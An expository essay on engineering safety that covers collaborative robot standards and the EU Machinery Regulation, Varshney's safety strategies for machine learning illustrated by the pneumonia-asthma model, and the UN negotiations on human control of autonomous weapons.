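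Engineers therefore treat a software limit as a safety function that will sometimes fail. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) cites a ceiling of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour for such functions. At that rate, one robot running day and night would have a dangerous failure about every 258 years, and a fleet of a thousand would have about four a year. A failure hurts someone only if they are in the robot's way.

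The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 uses this distinction to sort robots into two classes. In a Class I robot, the moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, the tool moves at up to 250 mm/s and the arm exerts at most 50 N. Manufacturers must determine these values at the arm's full capability, without relying on any safety function to limit it. All other robots are Class II. Because a Class I robot depends less on its electronics for safety, the standard allows its safety functions to be less reliable.

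Software can also lower a robot's effective mass in the formula. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm yield to a push as if it were lighter, and in their simulations this let the robots move faster within the limits. But the arm's actual weight doesn't change, so if the controller fails or reacts too late, the person is hit with the full force of the impact. Software limits are still useful because they let the same robot work quickly when no one is near and gently when someone is.

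### Sharp tools and faces

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 apply only to blunt contact. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks whether a "wimpy" robot is acceptable if it handles a knife. If a Class I robot pushes with its full 50 N on a blade tip of 0.01 cm², the pressure is 5,000 N/cm², about 40 times the limit for the breastbone. Weak motors do little to reduce this hazard, so engineers have to assess the robot, the tool and the workpiece together. The 2025 standard no longer defines a "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead.

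The force limit for the face is 65 N, and ISO does not double it for free impacts. DGUV's guidance says that the layout of the workplace should rule out any contact with the head. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. Designers can keep the arm's path low, turn edges away from the operator and put a transparent guard where some risk remains.

Even a Class I robot may hit a face too hard. An unloaded arm with 10 kg of moving parts, travelling at 0.25 m/s, would strike with a force of about 105 N according to the contact formula. The 50 N test in the new standard does not rule this out, because it measures how hard the arm squeezes, not how hard it strikes. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) accordingly treats the limits as a baseline that engineers must interpret for each task and setting.

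### Why a legged robot cannot just switch off

Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe because its brakes hold it in place, but a walking robot needs power to balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that if someone cuts the power to a humanoid in mid-step, its fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, 300 times the energy in the chest example. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but limiting the speed of the robot's arms would not reduce the energy of the fall.

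An emergency stop that cuts power at once is therefore not fail-safe for such a robot. It would be safer to keep the motors running until the robot has crouched or lain down, and then switch them off. But this requires working sensors, working software and a charged battery just when something has gone wrong, whereas a fixed arm's brakes can close by themselves when the current stops. Keeping the robot away from people is also only a partial solution, because humanoids are meant to touch and handle things, as an engineer quoted by Tech Briefs points out.

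ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots, which may have two legs, four legs or wheels, need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to the proposal, ISO had no standard for them. The committee is still reviewing the draft, and European standards bodies took up the project in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute. A study group of the engineering association IEEE has also called for ways to measure stability, test methods and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls, according to The Robot Report.

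### The revised standard and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO published the new ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its use in a workplace. Part 2 now includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066, including its limits on force and pressure. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 also lists almost every safety function a robot might need, with a default level of reliability for each. Designers may depart from the default if they do a more thorough risk assessment. The contact limits may change again, because work on a separate standard for them began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative safety*.

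On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts under the Machinery Directive. Manufacturers who follow a listed standard can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. On 20 January 2027 the EU Machinery Regulation, which is separate from the EU AI Act, will replace the directive and extend mandatory safety requirements to software and AI functions that the directive addresses only indirectly (van der Zwaan, 2026).

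Under the regulation, manufacturers must have an outside body assess products in six high-risk categories. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these categories. Some, such as vehicle lifts, are unrelated to AI, but two concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the other covers machinery with such systems built in. A camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops the arm when they come near could fall under these rules. A program that has only learned to pick screws out of a bin would not, because it has no safety function, but the robot that uses it must still meet the contact limits.

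It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the machine goes on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because training has already made the model's behaviour complex and hard to predict. On that reading, most safety functions based on machine learning would need an outside assessment, a service that companies like Intertek sell. The term more naturally describes a system that keeps changing in use. The difference also matters in practice, because an assessor can test a frozen model in the version that people will work beside, while a model that keeps learning may behave differently a month after the test.

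Manufacturers can choose motors that are unable to push the arm past the permitted speed and force. If a camera system then overlooks a worker, the arm may still hit them, but the blow will stay within the limits for blunt contact.

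## Machine-learning models: what can be made safe by design

The designer of a robot can make a collision milder by fitting a weaker motor, but a machine-learning model has no such part. Engineers give a training program a large set of examples, such as the records of past patients and whether they survived, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so a model can end up with a dangerous one that nobody chose. In a large model, the rule may depend on millions of numbers at once, so engineers can't remove it as they would a faulty part.

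Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, made an early proposal for what "removing the hazard" could mean in machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Varshney looked for a counterpart to each of Möller and Hansson's four strategies of safe engineering.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty about them. An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if its effect on people is severe enough, so a stuttering video does not qualify but a wrong diagnosis may. Like Hansson, Varshney uses "uncertainty" to mean that the probabilities are unknown, but has in mind cases where they could in principle be worked out with enough data.

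Standard training deals only with risk. It looks for the model with the lowest average error on the examples:

*average error* = (1/*m*) × Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of examples, *x*ᵢ is the data on patient *i*, *h*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's prediction, *y*ᵢ is what happened to the patient, and *L* measures how far the prediction is from what happened.

A model can score well on this measure and still be dangerous. The examples may come from a different population than the one the model will be used on. Even if the population is right, the examples may lack some rare kinds of patient, and the model's output for them then depends on assumptions built into the training method. An average over thousands of cases is also a poor guide to how the model will perform on the handful of patients a small clinic will see. And *L* usually measures the distance between two numbers, regardless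 of how much the mistake harms the patient.

For example, suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare condition. Model A misclassifies 50 of them and 100 of the other patients, an error rate of 1.5%. Model B misclassifies only 10 of the patients with the condition but 190 of the others, an error rate of 2%. Standard training favors A, although A is wrong about half the patients with the condition. If a second hospital adopts the models and one in five of its patients has the condition, A's error rate there is 10.8% and B's is 3.5%.

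Engineers call such a change in the mix of cases "distribution shift". According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), developers often encounter it when they train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at one that treats, for example, military veterans or people from rural areas.

Varshney reserves the four strategies for uses where mistakes can do serious harm and there is relatively little data to learn from, such as medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing. He thinks a website that picks news stories doesn't need the extra protection, because it can learn from billions of clicks and a bad pick hurts nobody.

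### Varshney's four counterparts

| Strategy | Counterpart in machine learning | What a hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Models that people can read; inputs with a causal link to the outcome | Have doctors check every term of the model |
| Safety reserves | A limit on how badly the model does in the worst case | Choose model B over model A |
| Safe fail | A "reject option": no prediction when none would be reliable | Pass an unusual patient to a doctor |
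| Procedural safeguards | Software that guides its users; code and data open to audit | Warn staff that the data contain few children |

For safety reserves, Varshney adapts the engineer's safety factor. The engineer lists the conditions *θ* that the model might meet, divides its error *R* under each by the lowest error *R\** that any model could achieve there, and looks for the model *h* whose largest ratio is smallest:

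minimise max over *θ* of *R*(*h*, *θ*)/*R\**(*θ*)

If A and B are the only candidates and the two hospitals are the only conditions, A's worst ratio is 10.8/3.5, or about 3.1, and B's is 2/1.5, or about 1.3. The engineer picks B and accepts a few more errors at the first hospital. The reserve covers only the listed conditions, so both models could still fail at a third hospital with an unfamiliar disease.

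The reject option has a similar weakness. Models usually report low confidence for cases near the boundary between two answers, where the examples overlap. A patient unlike anyone in the data may lie far from that boundary, and the model will then report high confidence without any evidence. Varshney therefore recommends that a person always examine rare combinations. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), a longer version of the argument, adds that human examination takes time. A system that has to act within milliseconds can only stop automatically, like a train with a dead man's handle.

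Varshney compares inherently safe design to an airship that contains no hydrogen. A complex model may learn quirks of its training data that nobody notices. People can find and remove these quirks if they can read the model, and engineers can keep some of them out by using only inputs with a causal link to the outcome. Either step may make the model less accurate on test data, but Varshney would accept that in exchange for less uncertainty. According to Varshney and Alemzadeh, the popular shortcut of using software to explain a complex model after training does not make the model inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

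### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma patients

The best-known case for readable models dates from the mid-1990s and involves a model that was never used in patient care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes it. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. They trained several kinds of model on past cases. Neural networks were the most accurate, but nobody could read them. Another method produced plain rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia.

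Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because their treatment worked so well. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner.

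The hospitals needed to know how patients would fare without treatment, but the data showed only how they fared after it. A hospital that followed the model could have sent asthma patients home, denying them the care that had made their risk look low.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what other similar errors it contained. For instance, pregnant women might also have done well because doctors treated them aggressively.

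The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a formula that gives each input one weight. It contained the same error about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight from negative to zero or positive. Logistic regression was less accurate than the neural network. On one set of patients, it had a 0.77 chance of rating a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 0.86 for the neural network and 0.5 for guessing.

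### What a better readable model found

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

*score* = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can view on a screen. A few more terms cover pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer together. The standard formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*score*)) turns the score into a probability of death. A score of −2.2 gives about 10%, close to the average for these patients.

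Suppose the asthma term is −0.4 (an invented figure). An otherwise average patient with asthma then scores −2.6, which gives a risk of 6.9%. If the doctors set the term to zero, the risk goes back to 10%. If they redraw it as +0.4, the risk is 14.2%. The other curves stay as they were, so the doctors can correct one mistake without retraining the model.

The new model scored 0.857 on the ranking measure, ahead of logistic regression at 0.843. According to Caruana, it was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. On this problem, a readable model no longer had to be less accurate. But each of the 46 inputs meant something to a doctor. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would explain very little.

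The curves revealed more errors of the same type. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rules of the 1990s had not shown the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, so the researchers had been right to worry about errors they could not see. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data contained no readings in that range, apparently because normal values had been recorded as zero. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) also warns of jumps in risk at round numbers, which almost always come from human habits or policies rather than biology.

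Caruana recommends keeping the asthma column in the training data, checking what effect the model has learned for it, and then editing that effect. He says that deleting the column before training does not solve the problem. The likely reason is that other columns, such as wheezing, are correlated with asthma, so the model would still learn part of its effect through them.

### Whether a readable model is inherently safe

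Setting the asthma term to zero removes a particular hazard from the model, so it is inherently safe design with respect to that hazard. Readability alone removes no hazard. Like clear drawings of a chemical plant, it makes weak points easier to find, but someone still has to look for them and be able to recognize them. Anyone with medical knowledge would question the asthma rule, but Caruana and colleagues also found a jump in risk at age 86, and they could not say whether it reflected how doctors treat very old patients or was a flaw in the model. Varshney's mapping is therefore too generous here, because requiring a readable model is closer to a procedural safeguard. It becomes inherently safe design only when someone uses the model's readability to remove a hazard.

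Restricting a model to causal inputs would not have prevented the asthma error either. Asthma affects whether a pneumonia patient survives, because it makes the disease more dangerous and also prompts better care. An engineer who kept only causal inputs would therefore have kept asthma. The data did not include enough asthma patients whom hospitals had sent home, and creating such cases for the model would have been unethical.

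Removing an input works better when the input has nothing to do with the outcome. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. The snow is irrelevant to which animal is shown, so removing it would improve the system, but a photograph has no separate "snow" input to delete. Engineers instead have to test the system by swapping the backgrounds and checking whether its answers change. Such tests find only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

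### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how a model's readability affects the people who use it. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and some also saw the formula behind the predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight.

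In the first experiment, 1,250 members of the public practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. The last two were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula understood it well enough to be better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model's mistakes on the unusual apartments. A second experiment with lower prices had much the same results.

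Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a visible formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a short note that pointed out the unusual apartments. The note helped people more than seeing the formula did, and it almost eliminated the difference between visible and hidden formulas.

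The participants were members of the public with no stake in the price of an apartment, and a doctor may be more careful with a patient. They also had to spot an error in a single case, whereas the specialists working with the pneumonia data could study the whole model for as long as they liked before anyone used it. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on a visible formula to protect people during use, but they provide little evidence about expert review beforehand.

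### The objection that safety belongs to the whole system

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe raises a more basic objection. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he argues that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. Developers of crime-prediction software, one of Dobbe's examples, can adjust its outputs until they meet some measure of fairness. But if police already patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version, creating a loop that no change inside the model can break.

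The pneumonia case supports him. Caruana points out that an insurer could properly use the unedited model to estimate how many patients will survive and what their care will cost. The same estimates become dangerous when a hospital uses them to decide whom to send home. The asthma term is a hazard only when the model is used for that decision, so an engineer who didn't know the model's purpose could not have said whether to remove the term.

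Other safety researchers have taken the same approach. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, bases safety cases on the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) describes technical, human and social lines of defence between a model's failure and any harm.

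A wide boundary has a drawback too, because it includes things a designer cannot control, such as future budgets. Thomas Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, counts regulators and elected officials among the people who keep a system safe, and budget cuts among the things that threaten it. At Flixborough, the works engineer had left and nobody suitable replaced him, which shows why staffing belongs in the analysis. Dobbe's objection is a convincing reason to look beyond the model, but work on the model is still worthwhile, because hospitals that use the edited pneumonia model avoid at least one known error however they are run.

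### What engineers can verify

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine-learning components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee steady performance in all operating conditions. Engineers can't check a learned component against a written specification, as they would an ordinary one, because they have only the examples it was trained on. They can mathematically prove some narrow properties, such as resistance to very small changes in an image, but these methods do not work for large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing instead.

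Testing alone cannot establish very low accident rates. In an example about lorries on a motorway, Dietterich sets the acceptable risk at one death per 10⁸ hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a lorry meets this target, engineers would need about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a death, or about 34,000 years of driving. A thousand lorries driving day and night would take 34 years, and by then the model would be long out of date.

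Simulation can speed up the search for failures. Dietterich reports a study of a runway-detection system in which 57% of the test cases chosen by a search method exposed failures, compared with 0.6% of randomly chosen cases. Engineers can then train the model on the cases it got wrong. This makes known errors rarer but does not remove the hazard. The results also apply to the real world only if the simulation resembles it closely enough.

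The National Academies also want each component to detect when it has left its operational design domain or meets something new. The detectors for this are often learned as well, so they make mistakes too. A network learns only the features it needs to tell its training examples apart, so it may miss the feature that makes a new object different.

### A simple limit around a learned component

Engineers can also leave the learned component as it is and restrict what its output can do. Dobbe says that building safety constraints into a model through training is notoriously hard, and recommends fail-safe mechanisms outside the model. A small conventional program can check each action before the machine carries it out. Because the program is short and follows written rules, engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct, which they can't do for the model.

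One example, from the University of York, is a drone with exclusion zones, which are areas it must not enter. Suppose that a learned program steers the drone, and a separate program compares its position with a map of the zones. The checking program has to step in early enough for the drone to stop:

*distance* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *error*

Here *v* is the drone's speed, *t* is the delay before it brakes, *a* is its deceleration, and the last term is the largest error in its measured position. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a position error of 3 metres, the distance is 2 + 10 + 3 = 15 metres. At 20 metres per second it is 47 metres. The formula does not depend on how the learned program works, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the proof.

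The check is added protection, like a cobot's software speed limit, because a fault or a changed setting can disable it. A tether too short to reach the zone would be inherently safe design, as would a drone too light to injure anyone it hits. The check is still much better evidence of safety than a low average error, because engineers can list every part that has to work: the map, the position sensor, the checking program and the brakes.

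Limits like this work only against hazards that someone can name beforehand. A hospital could have added a rule that no patient with asthma goes home without a doctor's approval. That rule would have caught the known error but missed the errors for chest pain and heart disease. Readable models help because they can show designers which limits to write.

A limit also needs an input that engineers can trust. An exclusion zone is a set of coordinates, and the drone can get its own position from a satellite receiver. The rule "Stay 15 metres away from people" is just as short, but the drone has to detect the people first, usually with a camera and another learned model. If that model misses someone, the checking program will not stop the drone.

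## Autonomous weapons: writing human control into international rules

An exclusion zone limits where a drone can do harm, even if nobody understands the program that steers it. Diplomats have drafted similar limits for autonomous weapons, and duties for the people who use them. After someone activates an autonomous weapon, it picks its own target by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored description, and attacks when the two match. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely operated drone is not autonomous if its operator chooses the target and decides to fire. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

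International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people. A commander can try to meet them by limiting in advance what a weapon could do, or by having somebody watch it and stop it in time. Most of the argument at the United Nations (UN) is about how much of each safeguard a commander needs, and whether states should agree on a treaty requiring them.

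### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group is named after the article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. It started from the premises that hardly anyone accepts a machine using force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon either. The group used "meaningful" to refer to whatever is missing from that person's control.

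The US Department of Defense had already chosen different words in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons (revised in 2023), which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement entirely before launch, for example by deciding that a weapon suits a stretch of open sea with no civilian ships, whereas control suggests some continuing influence over what the weapon does. "Meaningful" also implies a minimum level of control for every attack, while what is "appropriate" varies with the circumstances.

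The American wording more easily fits existing weapons such as ship defences that shoot down missiles too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. But it gives no way to tell when the level of judgement is too low. "Meaningful" has much the same problem until somebody lists what it requires, which the UN talks eventually did.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its members agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on a draft list of rules called the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

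The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American "appropriate" and "judgement" with the campaigners' "control", but the word "meaningful" does not appear in the document. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September 2026 side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

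### The measures in the December 2025 text

The December text follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some weapons and regulating the rest. Under the first tier, states must not use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For all other autonomous weapons, states "should" ensure human judgement and control through a list of measures. The table shows what each measure relies on and how it would apply to a weapon in the worked example that follows.

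| Measure | What it relies on | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | A setting made before launch | Truck-mounted radars only |
| Limit the duration | A setting made before launch | 30 minutes |
| Limit the area | A setting made before launch | 4 km by 5 km |
| Limit the number of engagements | A setting made before launch | One |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters by itself | A setting, unless a person approves a change | No pursuit beyond the area |
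| Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction or self-deactivation | A person at the time, or a timer | A stop signal and a timer |
| Have a person assess the legal obligations | That person's knowledge and judgement | The commander's decision to launch |

The limits on targets, duration, area and engagements cap the possible harm, much as storing less of a chemical caps the size of a leak. They work even if nobody is watching. But most of them are software settings, so they count as added protection. A small warhead or a short-lived battery, by contrast, would be inherently safe design.

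The deactivation measure is the only one written specifically to let someone stop an attack already under way. But the drafters joined its two parts with "and/or", so a state could satisfy it with a timer alone, without giving anyone the ability to call the weapon back.

The measure on mission parameters covers changes made through "real-time machine learning". Without it, the other limits would do little, because a system could extend its own area or redefine its own targets. The word "significantly" is the difficulty, since it doesn't give a figure. In September 2026 the chair replaced words such as "substantially", which he found unhelpfully ambiguous, with "material", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" doesn't give a figure either.

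Under the text, states should also give the people who use the weapons understandable displays, training and written procedures, and should counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The text also rules out any transfer of responsibility to machines. This keeps legal responsibility with people, but it does not by itself prevent a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be blamed.

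### A loitering munition over a valley

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck-mounted radar somewhere in a valley. She launches one munition with the settings in the table. The figures are invented.

The munition flies at 30 metres per second, so it can cover 54 km in the 30 minutes its timer allows. Without an area limit, it could strike anywhere within that distance of its launch point, a circle of about 9,160 km². The area limit reduces that to 20 km², or about 0.2%. If the software that enforces the boundary fails, the timer still keeps the munition within 54 km. If the timer fails too, the battery runs out after 40 minutes, or 72 km, and it is the only one of the three limits that a software fault cannot disable.

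The time limit also reduces the number of civilians the munition will meet. Suppose six civilian lorries an hour drive through the valley, and the munition has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for the radar. If it finds no real radar first, the chance of at least one such mistake is:

*P* = 1 − 0.99^*n*

Here *n* is the number of lorries. The chance is about 3% over 30 minutes, when three lorries pass, and about 30% over six hours, when 36 pass. The commander's information also goes out of date, because a look at the valley just before launch tells her roughly who will be there for the next half hour but not for the rest of the day.

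The munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it can hit only one thing, but twenty munitions with the same settings could hit twenty. They would also share any software flaw, so all of them might misidentify the same kind of lorry.

Ten minutes after launch, the radar truck drives out of the area. Under the December text, the munition may change its route inside the area but may not follow the truck unless a person approves a larger area. The commander has not had to do anything since the launch.

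The truck then turns back into the area and parks beside a school bus. It still matches the target description, it is inside the area, and the timer has 15 minutes left, so none of the settings prevents the attack. Somebody has to decide whether the radar is worth the likely harm to the children. Suppose the munition sends an alert 12 seconds before impact. The alert takes one second to arrive, the operator needs eight seconds to notice the bus and decide, and the stop signal takes another second, which leaves two seconds to spare. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator cannot stop the attack.

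Designers could make the munition come down in an empty field whenever it loses contact. This would be a safe-fail design, but the enemy could then defeat the weapon with a jammer, which is one reason armies want weapons that need no link. Even with a working link, operators may make the right decision on the basis of false information after a cyberattack. *Hollow Control*, a two-part post published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy West Point, is about this danger.

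The example also shows why lawyers disagree about settings made in advance. Attackers have a legal duty to verify their targets, which Sari (2026) divides into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the actual person or object to attack. The commander can do much of this work before launch for "radars of this type in this valley", but the munition singles out the particular truck. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual object, so nobody can completely fulfil it when activating the weapon. If that is right, a small area and a short time limit reduce the harm an error can do, but they do not complete the legal check.

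How the commander describes her target determines whether the rules would cover the munition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September 2026 that the final definition of a lethal autonomous weapon includes one that selects its own targets from a class, such as any radar of a certain type. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation. If the commander had already found three radar trucks and sent munitions after those three, the munitions might therefore be outside the definition, even though they would fly and strike in the same way.

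### What the final report left out

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The report defines the weapons, confirms that people have to exercise judgement and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation that wants a treaty, calls it "significantly watered down" and holds Russia and the United States, among others, responsible. According to its account, the final version:

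- no longer refers to design and development;
- covers only humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international law;
- drops the reference to ethical considerations;
- drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The first three cuts affect passages that were in the December text. For example, that text required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account "in the design, development, and use" of these weapons. None of the terms in the last cut were in the December text, but they were in the July 2026 draft, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

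Removing "design and development" goes against machine builders' practice of having designers deal with a hazard before users have to. A commander at the front can't add a timer or a stop link to a munition that lacks one. Rules on use still affect designers indirectly, since an army that must limit each attack to a set time needs weapons with timers. But the army may discover a missing timer only after it has bought the weapons.

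The case for dropping "predictable" and "explainable" was partly technical. One delegation, in another transcript from the United Nations, said that such terms have separate technical meanings. In its view, a system has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. This is fair, because nobody can predict a weapon perfectly, and a commander may foresee the effects of a munition without being able to explain why it selected one truck over another. The chair said that the final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Without any reference to reliability, though, a state could argue that an unreliable weapon meets this requirement because the state understands how often it fails.

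The chair also removed a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations objected to "shall" because it is treaty language, but the chair thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already have, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted this.

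A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed further elements it considered missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons, technical details of testing, and limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters. Some wording on mission parameters may remain. On the last evening of the talks, Türkiye said it read paragraph 36(d) as still allowing a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a human had authorised. Either way, the rule that keeps the other limits fixed seems weaker than it was in December.

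The wording on control may have changed too. The December text has "human judgement and control", but the chair, the United States and Türkiye all spoke of "control and human judgment". In the new word order, "human" need not apply to "control". Italy understood the report to mean that people exercise both, but "directly or indirectly". A commander who only sets a timer and an area could claim to have exercised indirect control.

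### Why the Red Cross wants rules beyond existing law

The ICRC, which promotes humanitarian law and helps victims of war, accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts contained a similar limit, but the July draft did not.

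The second proposal depends on how long a target's status lasts. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and a protected object afterwards, but it looks the same to a sensor at both times. A tank stays a military object. Restricting weapons to targets like tanks is a limit that works in advance, because it removes cases in which somebody would have to notice a change of status during the attack.

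People's status can change even faster, because soldiers who are wounded or surrender are protected from that moment. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces, criminals and terrorists may get hold of such weapons. The proposed ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", words also found in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

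The ICRC's argument rests on how combat works, not on measured error rates, and it does not rule out a future sensor that could recognise a surrender. It is still persuasive, because the commander in the valley example could describe a radar in advance but could hardly describe everything a surrendering soldier might do. The ban would not remove all danger to people, since a munition aimed at a tank also kills the crew, who may be climbing out to surrender.

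### The states that want a treaty, and those that do not

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By September 2026, 76 had said so, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to Perrin's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (2025).

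Austria argues that separate national rules and interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but could accept one that combines binding and non-binding parts. Because Panama saw little value in repeating the old discussions, it proposed cutting any such meetings to five days a year.

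Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It agrees that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also claims that these weapons have great advantages and can reduce harm.

The United States has been less blunt in public. It praised the final report, and during the September talks it said its main concern was that the text state existing law accurately, since states belong to different treaties. It wants experts to work out in more detail how that law applies to autonomous weapons, and states to share information about their own practice voluntarily. Both countries opposed a binding agreement in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international ‘killer robots’ pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster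 RTS. American law could become stricter without a treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, covers design and safety requirements for such weapons.

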